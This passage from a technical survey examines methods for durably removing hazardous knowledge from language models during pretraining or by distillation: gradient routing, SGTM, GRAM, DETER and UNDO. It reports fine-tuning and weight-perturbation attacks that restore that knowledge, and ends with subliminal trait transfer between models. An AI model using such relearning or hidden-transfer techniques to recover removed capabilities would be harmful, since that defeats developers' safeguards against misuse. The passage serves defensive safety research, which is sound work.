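Absorption can also extend to words that weren't labelled. In a 303-million-parameter model, Cloud and colleagues routed only the word "California" to one position in the activations, and that position came to represent Oregon, Texas and Sacramento as well. They also routed 20 virology-related tokens, such as "virus" and "genome", to reserved neurons in a 700-million-parameter model. Deleting those neurons at first raised the loss on both ordinary web text and the WMDP biology papers, with the larger rise on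 web text. After they briefly retrained the model on web text and fine-tuned it on two of the papers, the loss was still 0.18 above its original level on the papers but only 0.03 above it on web text. The result was almost the same when they excluded the 20 routed tokens from the calculation.

Shilov and colleagues developed the idea into selective gradient masking, or SGTM. In their main biology experiment, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads in each layer, which carry information between tokens, and 64 of the 4,096 hidden units. Let $\theta_{\text{forget}}$ be the reserved weights and $\theta_{\text{retain}}$ all the others. For text labelled as target, training computes the full gradient and then sets most of it to zero:

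$$\nabla_\theta = \{\nabla_{\theta_{\text{forget}}},\; 0\}.$$

Cloud and colleagues had blocked the gradient earlier, on its way back through the network. That disturbed the training of the remaining weights and still let some target-domain updates through. SGTM treats three kinds of text differently:

| Training text | When the model predicts | When the weights update | Reserved weights learn | Other weights learn |
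|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled as target | All weights active | Gradient for the other weights set to zero | Yes | No |
| Unlabelled | All weights active | Normal | Yes | Yes |
| Labelled as harmless | Reserved weights set to zero | Normal | No | Yes |

Switching off the reserved weights on harmless text trains the model to work without them. At the end of training, the developer permanently sets them to zero.

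### Target text without a label

Shilov and colleagues tested the effect of missing labels on a 64-million-parameter model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. Spanish was the domain to be removed and made up about 60% of the 1.2 billion tokens. They left a varying share of the Spanish stories unlabelled, as if a classifier had missed them. The filtered model became much better at Spanish even when only a few stories escaped the filter. The SGTM model's Spanish improved far more slowly as the share of unlabelled stories grew.

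They measured this as leakage. Let $N_u$ be the number of unlabelled Spanish tokens, and $N_e$ the number of Spanish tokens that would make an ordinary model equally good at Spanish. Leakage is the ratio of the two. With 20% of the Spanish unlabelled, it was

$$\frac{N_e}{N_u} = \frac{965{,}000}{144{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.007.$$

For filtering, the ratio is 1 by definition, because the model learns normally from whatever the filter misses. SGTM's leakage in the 64-million-parameter model stayed below 0.02 with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled, and smaller models leaked more. These figures may understate SGTM's leakage, because deleting weights can leave a model giving some tokens extremely low probabilities, which raises the loss and makes the model seem to know less than it does. Shilov and colleagues corrected for this in their main results but not in the leakage figures.

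They also found direct evidence of absorption. When they ran Spanish text through a trained model without any masking, it produced much larger relative updates in the reserved weights than English text did. In the other weights, English produced only slightly larger updates than Spanish. This model had trained with perfect labels, so the test shows which weights unlabelled text would update most once the reserved weights have specialised.

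SGTM left the model worse at English than filtering did. With 1% of the Spanish unlabelled, the SGTM model ended training about as good at English as the filtered model had been 80% of the way through. When Shilov and colleagues varied both kinds of labelling error, SGTM removed more of the model's Spanish than filtering did unless the classifier caught all of the Spanish, but its English was worse in most cases.

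The missing labels in these experiments were random, unlike a real classifier's mistakes. If a classifier missed a whole kind of text, the reserved weights might absorb little of what the model learns from it. The test with 20 virology tokens is somewhat reassuring, since those labels covered only a narrow part of the subject. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) studies monitors that systematically miss some cases and applies gradient routing to models with up to 32 billion parameters. However, it routes updates into small modules added to an already trained model, so it doesn't test the method in pretraining.

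Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) ran the largest pretraining test so far in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. Their method, GRAM, gives each target domain its own removable module. They trained models with 800 million parameters on ordinary text plus virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. The four domains together added only 1% to the training tokens. With complete labels, removing a module had nearly the same effect as filtering out its domain, and the resulting model resisted fine-tuning on about 500,000 tokens roughly as well as a filtered one.

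Roland and colleagues then removed half the labels. They scored each model by the share of an unfiltered model's training needed to predict the target text equally well, so a lower score means more complete removal. GRAM scored 0.60 and filtering 0.85. Even a score of 0.60 leaves considerable ability, though some of it is general language skill. Roland and colleagues attribute GRAM's lead to absorption but say they have not confirmed this directly. With complete labels, GRAM stayed close to filtering at every model size from 50 million to five billion parameters.

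They also came close to varying the breadth of the target, using a small model trained on children's stories. They kept the target's share of the tokens at 20% and divided it among 4 to 20 topics, each with its own module. Removal became slightly less complete as the number of topics grew. This is weak evidence about 20 scientific fields, because children's stories on different topics share most of their vocabulary.

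### Biology on Wikipedia

Shilov and colleagues also tested SGTM on removing biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. They labelled the articles with Wikipedia's own topic classifier and added no artificial errors. The labels were still noisy, because each article got only one and an article on medicine or chemistry can contain a lot of biology. They compared SGTM with a weak filter, which removed only biology articles, and a strict one, which also removed medicine, chemistry and earth science.

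They converted each model's loss into a compute penalty. A penalty of 7% means that an unfiltered model could reach the same loss with 7% less compute. The aim is a high penalty on biology and a low one on everything else.

| Test articles | Weak filter | Strict filter | SGTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 95% | 96% | 99% |
| Medicine, chemistry, earth science | 7% | 67% | 38% |
| Culture, geography, history | −10% | −15% | 5% |

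SGTM removed the most biology. It damaged neighbouring subjects less than the strict filter did, but far more than the weak filter did. The negative figures arise because the filtered models used the saved compute to train on extra articles about other subjects. SGTM's penalty on general knowledge is small, and the paper reports it as 5% in one place and 6% in another. Removing military history and warfare instead of biology gave a similar pattern.

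SGTM resisted fine-tuning about as well as filtering did. Relearning biology took 92 million tokens after either SGTM or the strict filter, 85 million after the weak filter, and 13 million after RMU on an unfiltered model. But the SGTM model was slightly worse at everything else when the attack began, which could have slowed its relearning. Shilov and colleagues repeated the attack on filtered models that they had stopped training early, at the same general loss as the SGTM model. In that comparison, SGTM was only as resistant as the weak filter. The SGTM model also relearned biology faster than the weakly filtered model at first, so SGTM seems to have hidden some of the knowledge instead of removing it.

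A developer can also get a model that keeps the biology from the same training run by saving a copy before deleting the reserved weights. Under the main settings, this copy was poor at biology, with a compute penalty of 85%. Looser masking with more reserved units reduced the copy's penalty to 30%, while the model with those weights deleted still had a penalty of 88%. A developer who wants a knowledgeable model for trusted users therefore has to accept less complete removal in the public one.

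### Training against the removed documents

DETER, by Glarou and Jaggi, keeps no separate weights for the target. Ordinary training runs on a filtered corpus, and every 50 steps the model takes one step in the opposite direction on documents from the removed part. Let $D_F$ be those documents and $\eta_t$ the current learning rate. The extra step is

$$\theta \leftarrow \mathrm{Update}\big(\theta,\; \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_F(\theta);\; c\,\eta_t\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_F(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_F}\big[\log p_\theta(x)\big].$$

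"Update" is one ordinary optimiser step that reduces $\mathcal{L}_F$, which makes the removed documents less likely. This is gradient ascent on the usual training loss. The multiplier $c$, which sets its strength, was 5 for the three smaller models and 3 for the largest. The extra steps add about 2% to the training compute.

The filter targeted medicine and discarded the documents that a classifier scored as most medical, up to 20% of the tokens. In tests, a cut at this level caught 99% of medical documents, but only 45% of what it removed was medical. That is far too imprecise for gradient ascent, which would also train the model against the harmless documents. Glarou and Jaggi therefore drew $D_F$ from only the top 5% of tokens, where 94% of the documents were medical. The model still trains as usual on any medical documents the classifier misses. Glarou and Jaggi did not test how much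 classifier errors matter.

The table gives the number of PubMed tokens needed to match the unfiltered model's loss:

| Parameters | Tokens needed after filtering and RMU | Tokens needed after DETER | DETER relative to filtering alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 170,000 | 390,000 | 3.1 times |
| 224 million | 170,000 | 470,000 | 4.1 times |
| 521 million | 160,000 | 1.58 million | 13.5 times |
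| 1.03 billion | 150,000 | 2.09 million | 20.4 times |

At the largest size, document filtering alone needed only 0.10 million tokens and token filtering needed 0.23 million. RMU started from filtered models here, so these figures are not a comparison of filtering with unlearning alone.

All of these attacks were tiny. The 2.09 million tokens amount to 0.01% of the pretraining data and about 51 fine-tuning steps, which an attacker with a collection of medical papers could easily manage. Undoing document filtering took only two or three steps, so one more step would have cut the ratio from 20 to about 15.

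Matching the unfiltered model's loss on PubMed also did not mean that a model had regained the medical knowledge. At 521 million parameters, Glarou and Jaggi measured each model's loss on the correct answers to medical questions. Before fine-tuning, the document-filtered model's loss was 1.37 above the unfiltered model's. Once fine-tuning had brought the two level on PubMed, the gap was 1.54. The document-filtered model had apparently learned the style of the papers but none of the medicine in the questions. The DETER model's gap fell from 5.33 to 2.32, about the same as the 2.34 for token filtering. In longer attacks of 8 and 16 million tokens on the two largest models, DETER stayed ahead of document filtering on these questions but ended level with token filtering. DETER's large lead on PubMed loss therefore probably overstates how much longer it would keep the missing facts from an attacker.

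### Damage to biology

At 1.03 billion parameters, DETER did modest damage to biology, the closest subject that the model was meant to keep. Its loss on biology exam answers was 0.59 higher than the unfiltered model's, while document filtering raised the loss by 0.44 and token filtering by 1.01. At 113 million parameters, DETER raised the loss by 1.01 and document filtering by 0.49. The lower multiplier in the largest model may explain some of DETER's improvement. On biology preprints, the damage was greater in the subjects nearest to medicine, such as immunology and neuroscience, than in the rest of biology at every model size.

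Much of the damage depends on how the optimiser stores its running record of past gradients, which it uses to shape each update. Glarou and Jaggi keep one record for ordinary training and another for the suppression steps. In a model with 224 million parameters, merging the two records raised the added loss from 2.0 to 54.1 on biology text and from 8.1 to 25.2 on medical text. Yet the model then took less fine-tuning to restore, so a developer cannot judge tamper resistance by how badly a model performs before an attack.

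Suppressing only the medical tokens in each document harmed biology performance less than suppressing whole documents, but it also made the removal easier to undo. In the smallest model, undoing it took 2.4 times as many tokens as after filtering alone, compared with 3.1 times when whole documents were suppressed.

### When to start

Glarou and Jaggi also varied when suppression began. They kept the number of suppression steps the same, so runs that started later had more frequent steps, and they adjusted the suppression strength to keep general performance similar. Each cell gives the fine-tuning tokens needed relative to filtering alone, followed by the added loss on biology exam answers.

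| Suppression starts after | 113 million parameters | 224 million | 521 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% of pretraining | 3.1 times; 1.01 | 4.1 times; 0.73 | 13.5 times; 0.70 |
| 20% | 3.0 times; 0.90 | 6.1 times; 0.72 | Not tested |
| 60% | 3.7 times; 1.18 | 6.8 times; 0.96 | 16.0 times; 1.02 |

Starting at 60% made the removal hardest to undo at every size, but it also did the most harm to biology. More frequent steps do not explain the extra durability, because using them from the beginning in the smallest model gave only 2.8 times. In the 521-million-parameter model, starting immediately kept about 85% of the late start's durability and did less damage. Glarou and Jaggi suggest that a network must separate medicine from other subjects before training can suppress it selectively, and that larger models reach this point earlier.

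They took the three start times from *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), a study of measures such as removing or rephrasing harmful text. Sam and colleagues found no single best time. With ordinary text generation, starting after 20% to 60% of pretraining often gave the most robust models. Starting at the beginning of pretraining worked better when the developer also steered the model towards safe answers during use. This study was about harmful behaviour, so its findings may not apply to knowledge of a subject.

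### During training or after it?

The best evidence that an unlearning objective works better during training than afterward comes from a comparison at 521 million parameters. Glarou and Jaggi applied gradient ascent to a finished, filtered model, using the same documents as DETER. Undoing the gradient ascent and the filter took 1.06 times as many tokens as undoing the filter alone, compared with 13.5 times for DETER, even though both methods raised general loss by about the same amount.

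Ordinary pretraining may make the difference. Gradient ascent on a finished model soon damages other abilities, so a developer has to stop early. In DETER, each suppression step is followed by 50 steps of ordinary training, which can repair that damage. This would also explain why gradient ascent, usually the crudest unlearning objective, gave the best trade-off of the seven objectives Glarou and Jaggi tried in their smallest model. It only has to push the model away from the target, because ordinary training restores the other abilities.

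The start-time results fit this explanation better than the idea that suppression has to begin before the model learns anything. If starting early were what mattered, suppression that started at 60% should have been the easiest to undo. A developer with a finished model and the original corpus might then get some of the benefit by resuming pretraining and mixing in suppression steps. Glarou and Jaggi did not test this, and their post-hoc version penalized drift from the original predictions instead of using real pretraining steps.

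Selective gradient masking supports acting during training in a different way, because it doesn't train the model to fail at the target. Its advantage over RMU comes from keeping most target-domain updates out of the weights that remain, and filtering does that nearly as well when the labels are good. Roland and colleagues' experiment also supports acting during training, since fine-tuning mostly reversed entropy maximisation applied to a finished model, while removing a GRAM module resisted fine-tuning about as well as filtering did.

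## Can an unlearned model be distilled into a fresh one?

An unlearned model can be distilled into a fresh one, at least when the models are small. A student that starts from random weights can learn to copy an unlearned teacher, and fine-tuning then restores the removed capability much more slowly than it does in the teacher. But the student needs about as much training as the original model did. A variant called UNDO requires less compute because it starts the student from a damaged copy of the teacher. It did well on models with up to 300 million parameters, but on a model with two billion it was not clearly better than existing methods.

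### Copying an unlearned teacher

The idea follows from the oracle-matching experiment, in which a fresh student copied an oracle without inheriting any hidden Korean. A developer who has no oracle can use unlearning to make an approximate one. Lee and colleagues first applied a standard unlearning method to the finished model, using small samples of text to forget and text to keep. They then trained a randomly initialized student with the same architecture to match the unlearned model's predictions, using the same Kullback–Leibler loss as in oracle matching.

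The student trained on the original pretraining text, including the target domain. Nobody has to label this text, because the teacher's predictions are already useless on the target domain and still useful on the rest. In the Korean experiment, entropy maximisation raised the teacher's loss on Korean from 3.47 to 12.38, about the level of random guessing, but raised its loss on English only from 4.94 to 4.99. The student therefore learned English from the teacher but learned only to guess on Korean text.

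Distillation is wasteful when the domain being removed is a large share of the corpus. Half of the student's training text was Korean, which a filter would have removed, so roughly half of its training went into learning to guess.

Lee and colleagues made teachers with gradient difference, entropy maximisation and RMU for both the Korean and arithmetic tasks. The students resisted fine-tuning better than their teachers did, and some relearned the target almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data.

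How well the student performs depends on the teacher. The weakest student was distilled from a teacher that had been treated with RMU to remove multiplication and division. The original model had scored about 87% on all kinds of arithmetic. After RMU, the teacher scored only 62% on addition and subtraction, which it was meant to keep, and still scored 6.8% on multiplication and division. Entropy maximisation gave a better teacher, which scored 80% on addition and subtraction and 1.3% on multiplication and division. That teacher was still about eight points worse than the original model at addition and subtraction, and a student distilled from it will copy that weakness.

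The protection seems to come from the new weights rather than from distillation itself. *SHRED* also trains a model to match edited predictions, but the predictions are the model's own and training starts from its existing weights. The paper reports that the resulting model withstands relearning attacks. That claim needs a comparison with an oracle, because Lee and colleagues trained a model from its existing weights to match their oracle, and it still relearned Korean quickly.

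### Starting from a damaged copy

Training a student from scratch is expensive, so Lee and colleagues looked for something between that and plain unlearning. Their method, Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs (UNDO), has three steps. The developer unlearns the target, damages the resulting weights, and then repairs the damaged model by distilling from the undamaged one. The student's starting weights are

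$$\theta_{\text{perturbed}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}} + \alpha\beta N.$$

Here $\theta_{\text{suppressed}}$ is the weights after unlearning, and $N$ is random noise drawn in the same way as a new network's starting weights. $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how much of $\theta_{\text{suppressed}}$ to discard, and $\beta$ sets the size of the noise.

| α | β | What the student starts from |
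|---|---|---|
| 0 | Any value | The unlearned model, unchanged |
| 0.25 | 0 | Every weight at 75% of its value, with no noise |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | Every weight at 40% of its value, plus noise at 6% of the usual scale |
| 1 | 0.1 | Only noise, at a tenth of the usual scale |
| 1 | 1 | A new random network |

Distillation stopped when the student reached 95% of the teacher's performance on the material to be kept, or after one pass through the pretraining data. $\alpha$ had a much larger effect than $\beta$ on both resistance to fine-tuning and the amount of training needed. At most values of $\alpha$, the size of the noise made little difference, so shrinking the old weights probably accounts for most of the effect.

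To compare settings, Lee and colleagues calculated a robustness ratio. Let $P$ be a model's performance on the target domain after a relearning attack. The ratio is

$$R = \frac{P_{\text{UNDO}} - P_{\text{unlearned}}}{P_{\text{filtered}} - P_{\text{unlearned}}}.$$

Suppose fine-tuning brings the unlearned model to 90% accuracy on multiplication and the filtered model to 50%. An UNDO model that reaches 70% would have a ratio of 0.5. A ratio of 0 means no improvement over plain unlearning, and 1 means the same resistance to relearning as a model trained on perfectly filtered data. Even a model with a ratio of 1 can relearn the target, since the filtered model can too.

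Lee and colleagues plotted this ratio against UNDO's training steps, as a share of the steps needed to train the filtered model. They tested values of $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.8, with five random seeds each. For Korean, resistance rose roughly in line with compute, and even an $\alpha$ of 0.2 slowed relearning noticeably. For multiplication and division, resistance improved meaningfully only once $\alpha$ reached about 0.55. The amount of damage needed therefore depends on the capability, though the two tasks also used models of different sizes.

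At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the resistance of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, while using 60–80% of the compute and needing labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data. The version Lee and colleagues published at NeurIPS 2025 gives the same figures.

The match is in resistance to fine-tuning, and the student may still be worse at the skills it was meant to keep. In the arithmetic task, the teacher's accuracy on addition and subtraction had already fallen from 87.5% to 79.5%. A student whose training stopped at 95% of the teacher's performance could score as low as 75.5%. The compute figure counts only training steps, so it excludes the compute used to run the teacher and train the original model.

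Lee and colleagues also compared UNDO with other unlearning methods on these two tasks. They set $\alpha$ to 0.6 and attacked every model with 40 and then 500 steps of fine-tuning. Gradient difference and entropy maximisation did well before the attack but deteriorated quickly under it. So did RepNoise and sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), although both are meant to resist fine-tuning. SAM looks for weights whose outputs change little when the weights change slightly. The longer attack undid much of the effect of both RepNoise and SAM. UNDO kept more of its effect than the other methods at each attack strength and came close to the filtered model.

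### The test on Gemma-2-2B

Lee and colleagues then tried to remove hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge from Gemma-2-2B, an open Google model with about two billion parameters. This is closer to a real case because they had not trained the model themselves and did not have its pretraining corpus.

The unlearning step was harder than in the small models. With the standard WMDP texts, methods other than RMU scored well on their own training objective but did not generalise to the WMDP questions, especially in biology. Lee and colleagues suspect that the forget and retain texts differ in many irrelevant ways, so a model can separate them without identifying the hazardous content. They had Gemini Flash turn both sets into questions and answers, which made the sets more alike, and used those instead.

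They unlearned each subject with either entropy maximisation or RMU, then applied UNDO with $\alpha = 0.25$ and no noise. They trained the student on 300 million tokens, of which 35% came from educational web pages, 35% from Wikipedia and most of the rest from synthetic conversations. Google had trained the original model on two trillion tokens, so distillation used 0.015% as much text.

Lee and colleagues tested seven attack scenarios at several learning rates and reported the most successful attack on each method. Some attacks used the WMDP papers and others used questions and answers. In several, the attacker first shrank and perturbed the weights slightly, a milder form of the damage UNDO itself does. RepNoise resisted some of the other attacks but was much weaker against this kind, which shows that a method can resist some attacks and still be vulnerable to others.

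UNDO made both unlearning methods more resistant in both subjects, but its average MMLU score was 4.88% lower. A weaker model may do worse on WMDP questions simply because it is worse at exams, so the fair comparison is between models with similar MMLU scores, and there UNDO had no clear advantage. In biology, no other method beat it on both MMLU and resistance, but several offered a similar trade-off. In cybersecurity, it was only competitive.

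Lee and colleagues think they trained the student too little. They had used an $\alpha$ of 0.6 in the small models, where UNDO was clearly ahead, but Gemma could not recover from that much damage. The table gives Gemma's MMLU accuracy after damage and retraining, where guessing would score 25%.

| α | MMLU after retraining |
|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 55% |
| 0.25 | 49% |
| 0.35 | 37% |
| 0.6 | 25% |

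At 0.6 the model was guessing. Even at 0.25, the setting in the main test, it lost a fifth of its score above chance.

Undertraining must explain at least part of this. At an $\alpha$ of 0.6, the Korean and arithmetic models needed about 35% and 20% of their pretraining data to recover. The same shares of Gemma's corpus would be 700 billion and 400 billion tokens, over a thousand times what the student got. Lee and colleagues expect that AI companies would have enough compute and data to distill at that scale, and might also have better distillation techniques.

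But this explanation is untested, because Lee and colleagues did not show that the trade-off improves as the student trains longer. They could have checked this on a smaller scale by fixing $\alpha$ and varying the number of tokens. Other differences could also matter. Without noise, every weight keeps its sign and its size relative to the others, so the damage may leave more of the hidden knowledge in place. English is also easy to separate from Korean, whereas hazardous biology shares most of its vocabulary and many of its facts with ordinary biology.

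The results also suggest that the target's share of the training tokens poorly predicts how well distillation will work. Korean made up half of the small model's corpus, and multiplication and division made up about an eighth of the corpus in the arithmetic experiment. Hazardous biology is probably a far smaller share of Gemma's corpus, yet it was harder to remove. This comparison is loose because the models differed in size and training budget. No independent group appears to have published a replication or a test on a larger model, so it is still unclear whether UNDO would do better with a realistic budget.

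### Would a classifier do the same job?

Fabien Roger, who with Deeb tested whether unlearning removes facts from a model's weights, has questioned whether unlearning adds much to distillation. As he understands RMU, it makes a model produce noise on text that looks hazardous and leaves its predictions on other text almost unchanged. If so, distilling from an RMU model is much like filtering the data with a classifier. A developer could label a small sample, train a classifier on it, and use the classifier to decide which tokens the student should skip. The student would copy the original model on the rest. The main advantage of unlearning would then be saving some compute, because one model acts as both classifier and teacher.

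Addie Foote, one of Lee's co-authors, replied that a student learns from its teacher's predictions, which can reveal unwanted knowledge even on harmless text. Unlearning changes those predictions, whereas a classifier only chooses the text. Roger suspected, with about 60% confidence, that an RMU model would leak in the same places as the original. Foote thought the small changes RMU makes to predictions on harmless text could be important, but neither had an experiment to settle the question.

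The team also argued that unlearning needs far fewer labels. Roger replied that a classifier also needs only a small labelled sample. O'Brien and colleagues' filter supports him, since they trained its classifier on labelled documents equal in number to only about 0.05% of those in their main corpus. UNDO's figure of 0.01% is still lower, but the difference is small compared with labelling an entire corpus by hand.

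The team also argued that a developer can adjust unlearning until the model behaves as intended, and only then distill it. With filtering, the developer learns how well the filter worked only after a full training run, as Anthropic's researchers did with their two-stage filter. Roger doubted that unlearning avoids this problem. A model may refuse to help with a weapon and still make informative predictions on the relevant pretraining text, and the student copies those predictions. A developer would have to check the teacher's predictions on that text, which is about as much work as checking a classifier.

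Roger seems right that the two approaches are more similar than they first appear, at least for RMU. The possible leak is the best reason to think they differ, and it is a reason to prefer changing the teacher's predictions to choosing the text. Because of it, a developer also cannot assume that a student lacks the removed knowledge just because its teacher fails the WMDP questions.

### Is the saving large enough?

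Roger also found UNDO's results disappointing. He had hoped that about 1% of pretraining compute might give nearly complete resistance, but by his reading, reaching half the resistance of a filtered model takes around 30% of the compute of training from scratch. He saw little reason for a company to run such an expensive and uncertain operation when full retraining or ordinary distillation would protect the model better.

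Lee and colleagues agreed that this took considerable compute, but said developers previously had no option between weak unlearning and complete retraining. They also thought the robustness ratio made the method look weaker than it was, because the attacker in their tests was extremely strong. Roger accepted that UNDO might help against weaker attacks, such as prompts that bypass a model's safeguards, even with only 1% of the compute. But the team had not tested it with that little compute.

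Foote was surprised that full distillation took about as much compute as retraining on filtered data, since a good teacher usually speeds up learning. She suggested two possible reasons. Her team had not tuned the temperature, which controls how strongly distillation emphasises the teacher's less likely predictions. They may also have trained the original models too briefly, which would make pretraining seem to need less compute than it normally does. If either explanation is right, UNDO could save more compute in a large model than it did in the small ones.

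Roger eventually accepted one use for a partial run. A company planning a full distillation could first run UNDO with about 10% of the compute to check whether the unlearned teacher produces a good student.

The method makes the most sense for a company that already plans to distil a model. Lee and colleagues note that developers already distil large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run, so unlearning the teacher first would add little to the cost. The method protects only the student, so if the company also releases the large model, that model's weights still contain the hidden knowledge.

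Roger expected better results from damaging only the weights that matter most for the target. The team suggested that the success of this approach depends on how broad the capability is and how widely it is spread across the weights. A single fact is often stored in a few places, so a developer might damage those and leave the rest alone. A broad skill such as deception draws on several others, including keeping track of what other people believe. The team guessed that lasting removal becomes effectively impossible beyond some level of breadth and spread, but did not estimate that level.

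He also suggested using unlearning objectives during pretraining, which is essentially what Glarou and Jaggi later did with DETER.

### Does lasting removal require damage?

Lee has since drawn a more pessimistic conclusion from the work, arguing in a personal essay, *bitter lessons from distillation robustifies unlearning*, that it may be impossible to make a finished model unlearn something lastingly without a lot of compute. Training finds weights that are useful for prediction, and the same weights support many abilities, so what people think of as one capability has no separate place in the network. Removing it means rebuilding the structure that supports it, and he expects the compute required to grow with the amount of structure that has to change.

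On this view, a developer has to damage a model substantially to remove its hidden knowledge, though damage doesn't guarantee removal. Lee expects the amount needed to vary with the model's size, its training length and the capability. He allows that suppressing the knowledge with little compute may be enough against less determined attackers. He also makes an exception for future networks whose inner workings are sparse and fully understood, because a developer might be able to find and remove a capability in those.

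If Lee is right, removing a narrow target should take less compute than removing a broad one. UNDO as tested would benefit little from this, because it shrinks every weight whether the target is one virus or all of medicine, and the developer then has to repair the whole network. Distillation therefore looks relatively better for a large target, where post-hoc unlearning would badly damage the model anyway, and looks hard to justify for a small one.

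Lee's argument is mainly an intuition that fits the failures so far, and one study offers evidence against it. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) compares 50 unlearning runs, each followed by the same fine-tuning attack. It splits each run at the point where the loss on retain text has risen by 0.1%. Unlearning from before that point lasted, but the attack usually reversed what came after. According to the paper, harming general performance makes unlearning easier to undo.

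The two findings concern different kinds of damage, so they conflict less than they seem to. The CIR experiment measures harm to the model's outputs that remains when the attack begins. Fine-tuning can repair that harm and may also bring back the target knowledge. UNDO damages the weights, then repairs the outputs before any attacker gets the model. A method could in principle change the weights a great deal without disturbing the outputs, and both findings are consistent with its unlearning surviving fine-tuning.

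The CIR result is encouraging for small targets, where a developer might remove a good deal before reaching the 0.1% limit. It is less encouraging for a domain such as medicine. Much of what a model learns about medicine also helps it predict text about biology, diet or insurance, so a developer would probably reach the limit with most of the domain still in place. The experiment also tested only one attack, and a stronger one might have reversed the earlier unlearning too.

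## Does hidden knowledge pass from teacher to student?

A student with fresh weights seems to pick up little hidden knowledge from a teacher that has unlearned the target well, but it can pick up more from one that has unlearned it poorly. Knowledge could reach the student through traces in the teacher's predictions, through target-domain text in the distillation corpus, or through weights that teacher and student share. Shared weights matter for UNDO, whose student starts as a damaged copy of its teacher. Experiments on subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to another through unrelated text, give some reason to worry about shared weights, though nobody appears to have tested this on an unlearned model.

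### Traces in the teacher's predictions

Foote argues that a teacher's predictions can leak knowledge even on harmless text. In her example, a company has data centres in two places, and the student should not learn about one of them. The developer deletes every sentence about that one from the corpus but keeps a harmless sentence about the other. A teacher that knows both places will give both a high probability when predicting the place name at the end of that sentence, so the student learns both.

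In arithmetic, the RMU teacher produced a weak student, which suggests that the teacher's quality matters. Compared with the entropy-maximisation teacher, the RMU teacher had kept more multiplication and division and lost more addition and subtraction.

It isn't clear which difference between the teachers was responsible. The RMU student may have copied the remaining correct answers, or the garbled predictions that RMU produces may make worse training material than even guesses. Distilling several teachers made with the same method would help to separate these explanations. Lee and colleagues had suitable candidates, because they tried entropy maximisation at eight learning rates before choosing one:

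| Learning rate | Accuracy on addition and subtraction | Accuracy on multiplication and division |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00006 | 86.0% | 12.8% |
| 0.00007 | 83.0% | 5.3% |
| 0.00008 | 80.8% | 1.8% |
| 0.00009 (chosen) | 79.5% | 1.3% |

If students of the first two teachers relearned faster than a student of the last, leftover correct answers would be the likely cause. A developer might accept some leakage because, in the table, the teachers that kept more of the wanted skill also kept more of the unwanted one.

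A teacher can also reveal knowledge of the target domain by predicting it much worse than uniform guessing would. Gradient difference raised the loss on Korean to 35.1, while giving every token the same probability would produce a loss of about 12.4. This teacher had learned to give the correct token an exceptionally low probability, and a student could in principle use that to identify the correct token. Distillation still made the removed knowledge harder to restore, so any such leak did not cancel the benefit.

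Foote's team got a worse result in a preliminary experiment on children's stories. They made a small model unlearn how to tell stories involving trees and distilled it into another small model, but the student was vulnerable to relearning attacks. In a related test, the student still did well on the target stories even though they were left out of the distillation text. Leaving out the target text worked much better when the target was Korean.

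Foote's explanation is that the stories to keep and the stories to remove had similar contexts. A story can turn to trees after almost any sentence, so a teacher's predictions on harmless stories include some of what the student should not learn. English text, however, rarely leads to a Korean word. Virology is probably more like the tree case than the Korean one, because it shares many contexts with the rest of biology. The success with Korean is therefore a weak guide to how much knowledge of a real hazardous domain would pass to the student.

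### Target text in the distillation corpus

The students in the Korean experiment used the Korean text only as context, because the loss depended on how their predictions differed from the teacher's, not on which token actually came next.

The oracle-matching experiment shows that this exposure taught them little. The oracle had no hidden knowledge of Korean, so its fresh student could have picked up Korean only from the text. Yet the student later learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle did.

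That reassurance depends on the training loss. If a developer added ordinary next-token training to speed up distillation, the student would learn the target domain directly from the text. Target text is also riskier with an imperfect teacher, because the teacher's predictions on a virology paper have many chances to pass on virology it has not fully unlearned. Removing the most obvious target documents from the distillation corpus seems sensible and would also save compute, but the tree stories suggest that it would not be enough by itself.

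### Subliminal learning

Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues described subliminal learning in a 2025 paper of that name, and a later version appeared in *Nature* in 2026. They instructed a teacher model to love a particular animal, such as the owl, and asked it to continue short sequences of numbers. They discarded replies that contained anything except numbers in the right format. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same base model on the remaining replies, without the instruction about owls. When asked for its favourite animal, this student often named the owl.

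The size of the effect depends heavily on the training settings. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026), students trained on 25,800 sequences from a teacher that favored cats. A student that trained only a very small LoRA adapter named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% for one that updated all its weights.

Developers usually update all the weights when they distil a model. Feng and colleagues got strong transfer when they did this with 500,000 distinct examples. Repeating 10,000 examples up to 40 times did not have the same effect as using more distinct examples in the larger adapters. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect disappeared when they trained every weight, and mostly disappeared when the system prompt in the test differed from the one in training. But their datasets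 had only 10,000 examples, and distillation uses far more distinct text than that, so their result offers little protection.

A short calculation shows why shared weights can have this effect. Let $\theta_0$ be the weights that teacher and student start from, and let the teacher's weights be $\theta_T = \theta_0 + \varepsilon\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the direction in which the teacher moved and $\varepsilon$ is a small distance. The student then takes a training step $\delta$. Following the argument in *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026), the squared distance between student and teacher changes by

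$$\lVert \theta_0 + \delta - \theta_T \rVert^2 - \lVert \theta_0 - \theta_T \rVert^2 = \lVert \delta \rVert^2 - 2\varepsilon\,\delta^\top\Delta.$$

If $\delta^\top\Delta$ is positive and the step is small enough, the student moves closer to the teacher. Imitation tends to make it positive. Let $J$ be the matrix that gives the effect of a small change in each weight on the model's outputs for the training text. The teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about $\varepsilon J\Delta$. A gradient step of size $\eta$ that reduces the squared difference is $\delta = \eta\varepsilon J^\top J\Delta$, so

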